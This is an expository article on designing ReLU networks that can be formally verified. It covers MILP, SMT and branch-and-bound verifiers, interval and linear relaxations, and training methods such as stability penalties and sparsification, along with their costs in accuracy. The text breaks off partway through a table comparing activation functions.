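# Designing neural networks that can be formally verified, and what it costs in accuracy and training

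## What it means to verify a network, and why most networks resist it

Formally verifying a neural network means proving that it satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated region. Testing can't establish this for images or sensor readings, because a region contains far too many inputs to try them all. Proofs matter most where one bad output can do serious harm, as in collision avoidance between aircraft, but they are hard to get. A verifier can run for 15 minutes on one small picture of a handwritten digit and stop without an answer, even when no known attack can fool the network on that picture.

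Much of the research goes into faster verifiers. Another line of work changes the network itself so that it is quick to verify, and accepts some loss of accuracy or some extra training. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) describe this as co-design in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They start from the observation that developers usually train a network before considering whether it can be verified.

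### The network and the query

A feed-forward network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every resulting number. Most verification research assumes the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For an input x and k layers:

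z₀ = x
hᵢ = Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, for i = 1, …, k
zᵢ = max(hᵢ, 0), for i = 1, …, k − 1
f(x) = hₖ

The entries of hᵢ are the pre-activations, the inputs to the ReLUs. The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, this layer has one output per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest output. Convolutional networks fit the same scheme, because every convolutional layer is equivalent to a layer of this form.

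A verification query consists of a network f, a region X of inputs and a property that the output should have for every x in X. In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in X that breaks the property, and they prove the property by showing that none exists. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

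The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Take an input x with correct class y and a perturbation radius ε, and let every coordinate of x change by at most ε. For images a common choice is ε = 2/255, which lets each colour value move two steps on its scale from 0 to 255. The worst-case margin is

m(x) = min [ f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) ], over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and all classes j ≠ y.

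If m(x) is positive, the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the region, so the network is robust at x. If m(x) is negative, some small change to the input produces a wrong answer.

### Complete verifiers

The ReLUs make this minimum hard to compute. If each ReLU is fixed as either active (positive input, passed on unchanged) or inactive (negative input, output zero), the network is a linear function on a region with flat sides, and linear programming quickly finds the smallest margin there. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns. A complete verifier, which given enough time always proves the property or finds a counterexample, has to account for all of them, ideally without checking each one separately.

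Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) turns each choice into a variable a that must equal 0 or 1. If the verifier knows that a pre-activation h lies between l < 0 and u > 0, four inequalities reproduce the ReLU's output z exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ h − l·(1 − a)

The constraints force z = h when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver then minimises the margin over the input and all the 0/1 variables together.

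Satisfiability solvers determine whether any assignment of values makes a formula true. Here the formula is "the input lies in the region and the output breaks the property". Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a solver for true/false choices with one for arithmetic. Writing each ReLU as an either/or leads to the 2ⁿ cases, and Katz and colleagues observed this worst case in practice. Their algorithm, Reluplex, gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU. It repairs violated bounds and ReLUs step by step, in the manner of the simplex method for linear programs, and only occasionally has to split a ReLU into two cases. Reluplex could handle ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each, whereas earlier dedicated tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

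The best tools now use branch and bound, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on the field's annual contest. The verifier first computes a quick lower bound on the margin. If that bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem, either by cutting the input region in two or by fixing one ReLU as active in one branch and inactive in the other, then bounds each part again. It stops when every part has a positive bound, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, gets much of its speed from graphics processors, which it uses to compute bounds for thousands of sub-problems in parallel, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data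 Parallelism*.

### Incomplete verifiers

The methods that compute the fast bounds can also be used alone as verifiers. They replace the true set of values with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains it. If everything in the relaxation satisfies the property, so does the network. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", because the point that violates the property may exist only in the relaxation. These verifiers are incomplete, but their "verified" results are as reliable as those of a complete verifier.

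Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest. It keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron and pushes them through the layers. For a linear layer the new bounds are

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A ReLU maps [l, u] to [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The weakness is that each neuron may take its extreme value regardless of what the others are doing, and the resulting slack grows from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin have figures on this, because their way of spreading a network over two processors forces some intermediate bounds to come from intervals. In a two-layer digit classifier, which needed no such substitution, the final bounds matched the single-processor reference almost exactly. With four layers the lower bound was off by up to 5.64, and with six by 792.

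Linear relaxations keep straight lines where IBP keeps numbers. On an interval with l < 0 < u the graph of a ReLU is a bent line, and the smallest convex set around it is a triangle:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

The MILP inequalities above give exactly this triangle once a may take any value between 0 and 1. Solving a linear program over all the triangles is still slow for large networks. CROWN, the method underneath α,β-CROWN, therefore keeps the top edge and replaces the two lower edges with a single line of slope between 0 and 1. It can then express the output bounds as linear functions of the original input, using little more than matrix multiplication, and the dependence between neurons largely survives. (A different kind of incomplete certificate bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.)

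### An example by hand

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so its true range on the region [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. Suppose we want to prove that its output stays below 1.5 on that region.

Interval arithmetic puts both pre-activations in [−1, 1], both ReLU outputs in [0, 1], and their sum in [0, 2], so the result is "unknown". An output of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1, but interval arithmetic cannot rule this out.

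The triangle relaxation does better. With l = −1 and u = 1, its top edge is (h + 1)/2. The first neuron has h = x, so its output is at most (x + 1)/2. The second has h = −x, so its output is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 because x cancels. The lower edges give a lower bound of 0, so the relaxation recovers the true range and proves the property. The relaxation is not exact in general, but it is here because the function reaches its maximum at the ends of the region, where the triangle has no height.

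Branching also tightens the interval bounds. On [0, 1], the second neuron is off and the first yields [0, 1]. On [−1, 0], the neurons swap roles, so both halves give [0, 1], but the verifier must now solve two problems instead of one.

If both biases are instead 2 and the region is [0, 1], then f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(−x + 2), and the pre-activations lie in [2, 3] and [1, 2]. Both are always positive, so each ReLU outputs its input unchanged, and f(x) = (x + 2) + (−x + 2) = 4 for every x. A verifier that tracks linear dependence on x finds this without splitting into cases. Plain interval arithmetic still returns [3, 5], so stable ReLUs alone do not make it exact.

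### Unstable ReLUs and the worst case

A ReLU is unstable on a region if its input can be either positive or negative there, as is true of both neurons in the first version of the example. A stable ReLU adds almost no work for a complete verifier, which can replace it with the identity or zero. Each unstable ReLU may double the number of cases to check. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

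In practice, a stable ReLU makes verification easier only if the verifier can prove it is stable from the bounds it computes. When those bounds are loose, the verifier treats some stable ReLUs as unstable and has to consider cases that cannot occur. In the third layer of Xiao and colleagues' digit classifiers, plain interval arithmetic overstated the number of unstable ReLUs by 128.5%, while a tighter variant overstated it by less than 36.8%.

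There is fairly direct evidence that instability itself makes networks hard to verify. One set of queries in the 2026 competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons without changing the function it computes. Ladner and colleagues describe the properties of the rewritten networks as harder to verify, although the two best tools still solved all 120 queries. If the same function becomes harder to verify, some of the difficulty must come from how the network computes it, which a designer can change.

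Nobody knows a way of splitting that avoids the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to even a simple property is NP-complete. Their proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. A benchmark in the competition uses a reduction of this kind, encoding a formula with v variables and c clauses as a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 on a 0/1 input only if that input satisfies the formula, and the second is positive whenever any input value is not 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

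*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and for simple specifications, so making a network shallow does not by itself guarantee that it is easy to verify. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the hardness proof to networks that use only ReLUs. It also fills a gap in an earlier argument, which treated a counterexample as a short certificate without bounding how many digits its coordinates need.

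NP-completeness is a result about the hardest networks and queries. Four of the competing tools still solved all 100 of the 3-SAT queries, which used formulas of up to 100 variables. NP-completeness also doesn't determine how hard it is to verify a network that was designed for verification.

### Robust, and provably robust

Adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst perturbed inputs an attack can find, produces networks that withstand attacks very well but are hard to prove robust. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a convolutional network this way on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.1 it classified 99.47% of clean test images correctly, and still classified 98.97% correctly under a strong combination of attacks. They then gave a state-of-the-art complete verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images. It could not prove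 the network robust on any of them, so the paper reports the network's certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten images are a small sample, but the result was the same for every adversarially trained network in the comparison, on two sets of photographs as well as on the digits.

The share of inputs on which a network is robust lies between the share that a verifier can prove robust and the share that attacks fail to break. For the digit network, those limits are roughly 0% and 99%. The upper limit may be too high because attacks can miss counterexamples. The 2026 competition included synthetic queries, some with counterexamples hidden from projected gradient descent, the usual attack. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that relies on this attack, found no counterexamples in the synthetic queries, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Networks trained in the ordinary way may have far fewer hidden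 counterexamples, but nobody can know without a proof. Certified training, which builds the verifier's bounds into the training loss, brings the two limits much closer together.

### What current verifiers handle

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, using common file formats and hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties by combining linear relaxations with branching, while SuperSimple, which uses linear relaxations without branching, proved 544. This gap somewhat understates what relaxations can prove alone, because the organisers of several benchmarks had removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove.

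The overall rate hides large differences between networks, as these results for α,β-CROWN show:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, large image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
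| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The ACAS Xu queries once took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186, taking at most two minutes per query. Parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty. The largest network in the table was not hard to verify, partly because some of its queries change only a single pixel, while the smallest image classifiers, two transformers with two and three layers, left 77 of 200 queries unsolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That claim is hard to check because the benchmark's creators had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would rarely be caught.

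Even a correct proof has a limit, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers run networks in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues warn that inputs extremely close to a decision boundary may be classified differently depending on the software that evaluates them.

### Four quantities

Comparisons of network designs often use four measurements. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves robustness within the perturbation radius. Verification time is how long the verifier takes per query, up to a time limit at which it gives up. Training overhead is the computing time, memory and tuning that the design needs beyond ordinary training.

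Standard and certified accuracy do not rise and fall together, and certified accuracy depends on how long the verifier may run. The competition report includes two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, both with certified training at ε = 2/255. The narrower network had a standard accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. The wider one reached 85.37% and 60.28%, but its lower certified accuracy may reflect timeouts rather than weaker robustness. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for the narrow network and 14.33% for the wide one. If all those images were robust, the certified figures would rise to 72.62% and 74.61%, putting the wide network ahead. Across six networks of this kind, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out, which at 1,000 seconds each comes to more than 800 hours of computation without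 an answer.

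## Training for sparse weights and stable ReLUs

Xiao and colleagues at MIT showed in 2018 that training can produce networks with few non-zero weights and few unstable ReLUs, which complete verifiers can check faster. Other researchers were already training networks to suit a particular relaxation, but a network trained for one certification method could do very badly under another. In one comparison of two methods, each could prove robustness for less than 10% of inputs on the network trained for the other. The MIT group wanted to help any complete verifier, including future ones, so they changed only the network.

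Most of their experiments use a small classifier with two convolutional layers, of 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 units. They trained it adversarially and then gave a MILP verifier up to 120 seconds per test image.

### Fewer and smaller weights

In the MILP encoding, a zero weight removes a term from the equation for a pre-activation, and a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero drops out of the problem along with its 0/1 variable. The solver uses these equations in every branch of its search, so removing a term saves work in each one.

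Small weights also narrow the interval computed for each neuron's pre-activation. If a neuron's inputs have weights w₁, w₂, … and lie in intervals of widths d₁, d₂, …, interval arithmetic gives its pre-activation an interval of width |w₁|d₁ + |w₂|d₂ + …. A narrower interval is less likely to contain zero.

Xiao and colleagues used three simple techniques. The first, l1 regularisation, adds the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss, multiplied by a small constant (0.00002 for MNIST). This penalty pushes every weight toward zero equally, whatever its size, so many weights end up at or near zero. Small weight pruning then sets any weight with magnitude below 0.001 to zero. ReLU pruning counts how often each ReLU is active on the training images. It replaces a ReLU with a constant zero if the ReLU is active on fewer than 10% of the images, and with the identity function if it is inactive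 on fewer than 10%.

The table shows results on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Each row adds one step to the row above, and the last row adds the stability penalty described below. Build time is how long the verifier takes to compute bounds and set up the MILP, and solve time is how long the search takes.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Build time | Solve time |
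|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| + l1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 79 s | 22.0 s |
| + small weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 19 s | 11.7 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 9.6 s | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 5.0 s | 0.5 s |

The 19% covers only the first 100 test images, with a limit of an hour each. The other rows cover all 10,000 images, with a limit of two minutes each, so the real gap between the first two rows is larger than it looks.

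The biggest step, l1 regularisation, lowered standard accuracy by 0.17 points. It also removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs, so missing terms can't explain the whole improvement. Small weight pruning isolates the effect of missing terms better because it left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged. It cut solve time by nearly half and build time by three quarters.

Adversarial training already favours small weights somewhat. For a linear network f(x) = Wx + b, a perturbation of size ε can change an output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of that output's weights. Training against the worst perturbation therefore works much like l1 regularisation. The first row of the table shows that this effect is far too weak on its own.

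*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) uses sparse weights for the same purpose outside image classification, in networks that classify the operating point of an electricity grid as safe or unsafe. A proof covers every operating point in a range around a given one. The paper also encodes the network as a MILP, and it combines weight sparsification with tighter bounds to keep the MILP tractable on test grids of 9, 14 and 162 nodes.

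### A penalty built from the signs of the bounds

Sparse training reduces instability only as a side effect. To reduce it directly, Xiao and colleagues started from the bounds l and u on each pre-activation. The product sign(u)·sign(l) is 1 if both bounds have the same sign, so that the ReLU is stable, and −1 if they lie on either side of zero. Training should make this product as large as possible, but it is a step function. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. The smooth substitute is

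F(u, l) = −tanh(1 + u·l),

which training adds to the loss for every ReLU, multiplied by a small weight. The minus sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise.

A ReLU with bounds 1 and 2 has u·l = 2, so F = −tanh(3) ≈ −0.995, which is almost the lowest possible value. Bounds of −2 and −1 give the same result, because the penalty is the same for "always active" and "always inactive" ReLUs. A ReLU with bounds −1 and 2 is unstable and has u·l = −2, so F = −tanh(−1) ≈ 0.762.

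For an unstable ReLU, gradient descent raises the lower bound and reduces the upper one. The gradient for each bound is proportional to the size of the other, so the bound closer to zero moves faster. In the example, the lower bound of −1 has twice the gradient of the upper bound of 2, so the neuron moves towards being always active. The curve is steepest where u·l = −1 and almost flat far from that point. A ReLU with bounds −2 and 5 has u·l = −10, where the slope is less than a millionth of its maximum. The penalty therefore has hardly any effect on neurons with very wide bounds.

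The bounds come from interval arithmetic, since computing them with linear programs at every training step would take too long. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range of each ReLU's input, so the penalty applies to every unstable ReLU but also to some stable ones, which restricts the network for no benefit. The small networks were trained with the paper's tighter variant of interval arithmetic, which cancels terms across layers whose ReLUs are always active. This variant needs more memory and time, and on CIFAR-10 it required cutting the batch size from 128 to 16.

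With plain intervals, certified accuracy on MNIST was practically the same at ε = 0.1 (94.32%). At ε = 0.2 and 0.3, it was lower than that of the network trained without any penalty.

### What stability costs

The weight on the penalty sets the trade-off. With a fairly large weight, the MNIST network at ε = 0.1 had only 16% as many unstable ReLUs as without the penalty, and the solver was 65 times faster, for one point of standard accuracy. With weights chosen to cost less than half a point, the speed-up was between 4 and 13 times. On CIFAR-10 the method gained less and cost more:

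| Setting | Standard accuracy without → with penalty | Certified accuracy without → with penalty | Solver speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% | 13× |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% | 8× |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% | 4× |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% | 1.6× |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% | 3.7× |

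In the last row certified accuracy nearly triples, but the network probably did not become more robust. Without the penalty, attacks failed on 31.28% of the images and the verifier proved 7.09% robust, so the true share of robust images lies between the two. With the penalty, the verifier proved 20.27% robust and found counterexamples for all but 22.74%. This range is much narrower, partly because its upper end fell. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain in certified accuracy mainly to proofs that now finish within two minutes, and they suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs. They also list a network that another group had trained directly on relaxation bounds. It did better on both measures, with 54.20% standard and 35.20% certified accuracy, though at a slightly smaller radius.

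The speed-ups refer to solve time alone. For the MNIST network with 94.33% certified accuracy, total build and solve time fell from about 16 seconds to 5.5, a threefold speed-up compared with 13-fold for solving alone. For a larger, six-layer network at ε = 0.1, building the MILP took 157 seconds, while solving it took only 0.27 seconds per image. Some solves also took a long time even though few unstable ReLUs remained, and the researchers could not explain why.

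### Weights of one sign

ReLU stability matters most to verifiers that split cases. In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues focus instead on the interval bounds that many verifiers compute before any splitting. They propose keeping these bounds accurate by giving all the weights within a layer the same sign.

Their example has two inputs, each between −0.01 and 0.01. One hidden value is the sum of the inputs, so it lies within ±0.02. Another is three times that sum, so it lies within ±0.06. The output is five times the first value minus three times the second, which equals −4 times the sum of the inputs and stays within ±0.08. Layer-by-layer intervals give ±(5 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.06) = ±0.28, because this calculation allows the first hidden value to be at its maximum while the second is at its minimum.

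If the −3 becomes +3, the intervals still give ±0.28, but that is now the exact range, since the output is 14 times the sum of the inputs. Lin and colleagues prove that when each matrix in a chain of linear layers has weights of only one sign, intervals computed layer by layer are as tight as intervals computed once for the product of all the matrices. Same-sign weights make the intervals more accurate but not smaller, so a network still needs a small enough true range to satisfy the property.

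A strict rule would be too restrictive. In a network with only positive weights, brightening any pixel could never lower the score of any class. So Lin and colleagues use a penalty, which charges nine times as much for the size of the negative weights as for the positive ones. They add it to the ordinary loss L₀ as

L = α·L₀ + (1 − α)·Lᵥ,

where Lᵥ is the penalty and α, between 0 and 1, sets the trade-off. After training, the negative weights are close to zero.

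They tested three fully connected MNIST networks and one small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. On the two-layer MNIST networks, the share of queries that the verifier finished within 60 seconds rose as high as 90%. This share includes counterexamples as well as proofs, so it isn't certified accuracy. They also attacked the networks to check that the rise didn't come simply from counterexamples becoming easier to find. Resistance to attack improved along with verifiability when the loss had no robustness term, but declined somewhat on MNIST when it had one.

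Values of α just below 1 gave large gains with little loss of accuracy, and lower values reduced accuracy more. When the loss also included a robustness term, the five-layer network worked only within a narrow range of α, outside which results varied greatly between training runs. Lin and colleagues leave open whether accuracy and verifiability conflict in this case or training fails to find a good solution.

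### Sparsifying a finished network

All of these methods require training with the extra loss. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, start from a finished network and replace its weights one layer at a time. For each layer they look for the weights and biases with the smallest total absolute value that satisfy three conditions on every image in a validation set:

- the network still predicts the correct class, if required by a set margin;
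- the layer's outputs change by no more than a chosen tolerance;
- every ReLU from that layer onwards stays in its current state, active or inactive.

Because the last condition fixes the ReLU states, each layer requires just one linear program. The whole procedure took between 40 seconds and about ten minutes for networks with two to eight hidden layers.

Many weights can become zero even when the tolerance is zero, meaning that the outputs on the validation images may not change at all. A first-layer neuron in an MNIST network has 784 weights, and many choices of these weights produce the same outputs on the 200 validation images. However, the linear program does not constrain the network on other images, so its accuracy on them can fall. With a tolerance of 0.3, the accuracy of the largest network fell from above 90% to about 80%.

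Baninajjar and colleagues measured the gain on 200 further images with ERAN, an incomplete verifier. For a network with five layers of 100 neurons, the share of images proved robust at a radius of 0.02 rose from 13.5% to 74.5%. At 0.03 it rose from 0.5% to 38%, or from one image to 76, which is the source of their headline figure of 76 times more verified samples. At 0.07 ERAN proved no images robust for either version.

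Results from an incomplete verifier don't show whether the sparse network is more robust or only easier to analyse. To separate the two, the complete verifier Marabou was run on the smallest network, with 1,800 queries (200 images, nine wrong classes each) and a limit of ten minutes per query. For the original network, Marabou proved robustness in 41 queries and timed out in 954. For the sparse one, it proved robustness in 1,237 and timed out in 288. In 269 queries, it found a counterexample for the original network but proved the sparse one robust, so some of the gain is real robustness. The change never removed robustness that Marabou had proved for the original network. For larger networks, more than three quarters of the queries timed out, so it is unknown whether these findings hold for them.

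The method was also tested on medical signals, with one small convolutional network per patient. For detecting irregular heartbeats, mean accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.0%, and the verifiers proved up to 34 times as many samples robust. For detecting epileptic seizures, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%. Making the seizure networks equally sparse by deleting their smallest weights instead reduced accuracy to 68.4%.

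Simply deleting weights did little to help verification either. Another group had pruned 10% to 90% of the weights from a seven-layer MNIST network, and none of the pruned versions was easier to verify than the original. Xiao and colleagues' solver, by contrast, ran almost twice as fast after pruning, probably because the verifiers were different. A MILP solver benefits from every term removed, whereas an incomplete verifier fails when its bounds are loose, and removing the smallest weights barely changes the bounds.

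### Comparing activation states directly

The stability penalty depends on interval bounds, which are loose in deep networks and are computed for a single perturbation radius. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) avoid these bounds in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. For each training image x, they search, as an attacker would, for a nearby image x′ on which the network's neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave on x, and they add a penalty for that difference to the loss.

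Counting the ReLUs that switch state between x and x′ would again give a step function, so they instead compute the cosine similarity between each hidden layer's pre-activation vectors, v for x and v′ for x′. This similarity, v·v′ / (|v||v′|), is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. Layers with fewer neurons count for more, and a separate term keeps the outputs similar. The measure is only a rough guide to stability, because the neurons most likely to switch state are those with small pre-activations, which affect the cosine least. For example, the vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although the second neuron has switched state.

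The method still works fairly well. Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and verified them with α,β-CROWN, allowing two minutes per image. On a network with 1.9 million parameters, the method reached 46.3% certified accuracy at ε = 0.2, compared with 2.3% and 0.2% for two kinds of adversarial training and 1.5% for training with the stability penalty. Standard accuracy was between 99.0% and 99.3% for all four. At ε = 0.3, the verifier could not certify any images for any of them.

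Liu and colleagues' comparison of their method with the stability penalty is less convincing than it appears. They report certified accuracies of 7.0% for the penalty and 60.1% for their own method at ε = 0.3, on the small network that Xiao and colleagues had used. Xiao and colleagues had reached 80.68% at the same radius with an older verifier, though their standard accuracy was about 1.5 points lower than the new method's. The likely reason is that the original recipe also included adversarial training, l1 regularisation and pruning, whereas Liu and colleagues describe their baseline by its loss alone. The two losses also work well together. On the large network at ε = 0.2, training first with the stability penalty and then with both losses raised certified accuracy from 1.5% to 88.5% and lowered standard accuracy by half a point.

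On CIFAR-10 the price is again higher. With default settings at ε = 8/255, the smallest network had a standard accuracy of 51.8%, against 56.0% for the stability penalty and 62.8% for one form of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues therefore also tuned the methods to similar standard accuracies, at ε = 2/255 and on 200 images:

| CIFAR-10 network | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
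|---|---|---|---|
| 165,000 parameters | Stability penalty | 69.3% | 44.5% |
| | Neuron consistency | 69.0% | 46.0% |
| | Stability penalty, tuned for accuracy | 75.0% | 1.5% |
| | Neuron consistency, tuned for accuracy | 75.0% | 33.0% |
| 2.5 million parameters | Stability penalty | 78.0% | 2.5% |
| | Neuron consistency | 77.0% | 25.6% |
| | Neuron consistency, tuned for accuracy | 83.3% | 1.0% |

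At 69% accuracy the methods differ by three images. Consistency training has a clear advantage on the larger network, and on the smaller one when only a small loss of accuracy is acceptable. But ordinary training of the larger network gives 84.2% accuracy. Reaching a certified accuracy of 25.6% lowers that by about seven points, and if only one point is given up, certified accuracy is close to zero.

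### Improving the verifier instead

Another way to speed up verification is to improve the verifier and leave the network alone. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that methods which retrain a network, or replace its unstable ReLUs with linear functions, don't verify the original network. Their tool, VeriStable, exploits stability without changing any weights.

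VeriStable relies on the fact that a ReLU can be unstable on the whole input region but stable on part of it. When the verifier fixes one ReLU as active or inactive, it restricts the remaining inputs, and other ReLUs may become stable. After each round of splitting, VeriStable looks for these by selecting the undecided ReLUs with a bound closest to zero and tightening their bounds with a solver. In the worked example, one neuron starts with bounds of −0.16 and 0.9. A linear program raises the lower bound to 0, so the neuron is always active and the search does not need to split it. Each ReLU settled this way removes a whole branch from the search tree below that point.

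Duong and colleagues report that VeriStable solves 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the verifier it extends. That figure also includes the effects of searching in parallel and restarting the search when it gets stuck.

Better verifiers have already made some retraining unnecessary, as with the ACAS Xu networks and one of the adversarially trained networks tested by Liu and colleagues. That network has nearly the same layout as the one in the first row of the MIT table but had no sparsity or stability training. α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 95.0% of images at ε = 0.1, in under five seconds on average, whereas the 2018 verifier proved the older network robust on 19% with an hour per image. Some of that difference comes from training, because the newer network was trained against perturbations three times as large. The rest must come from six years of progress in software and hardware.

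This route doesn't reduce accuracy, and it is the only one available if the network is already in use and its owner needs a proof about that exact network. A verifier can't make a ReLU stable on a region where it switches, so the exponential worst case remains. Duong and colleagues built a set of 90 deliberately hard queries on MNIST networks with between 700 and 5,100 neurons, and 39 of them were not solved by any verifier in their study.

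Retraining can make unstable ReLUs stable, but the resulting proofs apply only to the new network, which is usually less accurate. After adversarial training, the larger CIFAR-10 network of Liu and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 77.8% and withstood attacks on about 60% of images, but α,β-CROWN could prove only two of 200 images robust with a three-minute limit for each. After consistency training, its standard accuracy was 77.0%, and the verifier proved 51 robust under the same time limit.

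## Choosing or replacing the activation function

Stability training keeps the network's ReLUs and encourages each one to stay in a single state. A designer can also change the activation function, either for the whole network or for selected neurons. Xiao and colleagues did this to a limited extent when they replaced rarely switching ReLUs with zero or the identity function.

An activation function suits verification for one of two reasons. The first is that it consists of a few straight pieces, so a verifier can split a neuron into cases and represent each case exactly. ReLU, the absolute value (used in some networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant) and the sign function (used in binarised networks) each have two pieces. The second reason is that the function curves so gently that two straight lines enclose it closely over the range of inputs the neuron can receive.

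### How closely two lines fit

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, judge a linear relaxation by the area between its upper and lower lines. A smaller area often leads to tighter bounds on the network's output. On the interval [−1, 1], the area equals the interval's length, 2, times the vertical distance between the lines at x = 0.

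The top edge of ReLU's triangle has height 0.5 at x = 0, and the best lower lines pass through the origin, so the area between the upper and lower lines is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small fixed slope, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. Parametric ReLU makes this slope, α, a trainable parameter. The original motive had nothing to do with verification. As the survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) explains, a ReLU can end up with negative inputs for all the training data, and it then outputs zero everywhere and stops learning. The effect on verification follows from the identity

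PReLU(x) = αx + (1 − α)·ReLU(x).

The term αx is linear, so it adds no error. For α between 0 and 1, the area is therefore 1 − α times that of ReLU on any interval. A slope of 0.01 reduces the area by only 1%, a slope of 0.5 halves it, and a slope of 1 makes the activation function the identity.

For inputs between −1 and 1, the best upper line for the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent curve, tanh, starts at the left end, (−1, −0.7616), and touches the curve again near x = 0.46. Its slope is 0.8162, so its height at x = 0 is 0.8162 − 0.7616 = 0.0546. The lower line is its reflection through the origin, so the vertical gap between the lines is 0.1092 and the area between them is 2 × 0.1092 ≈ 0.22.

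GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. On [−1, 1] its graph bends upwards. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve and has height 0.341 at x = 0, while the lower line touches the curve at the origin. The area between the two lines is 0.68.

The table adds the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and gives the smallest possible areas before and after a split at zero, as well as on a wider interval.

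| Activation | Area on [−1, 1] | Same, after a split at 0 | Area on [−4, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
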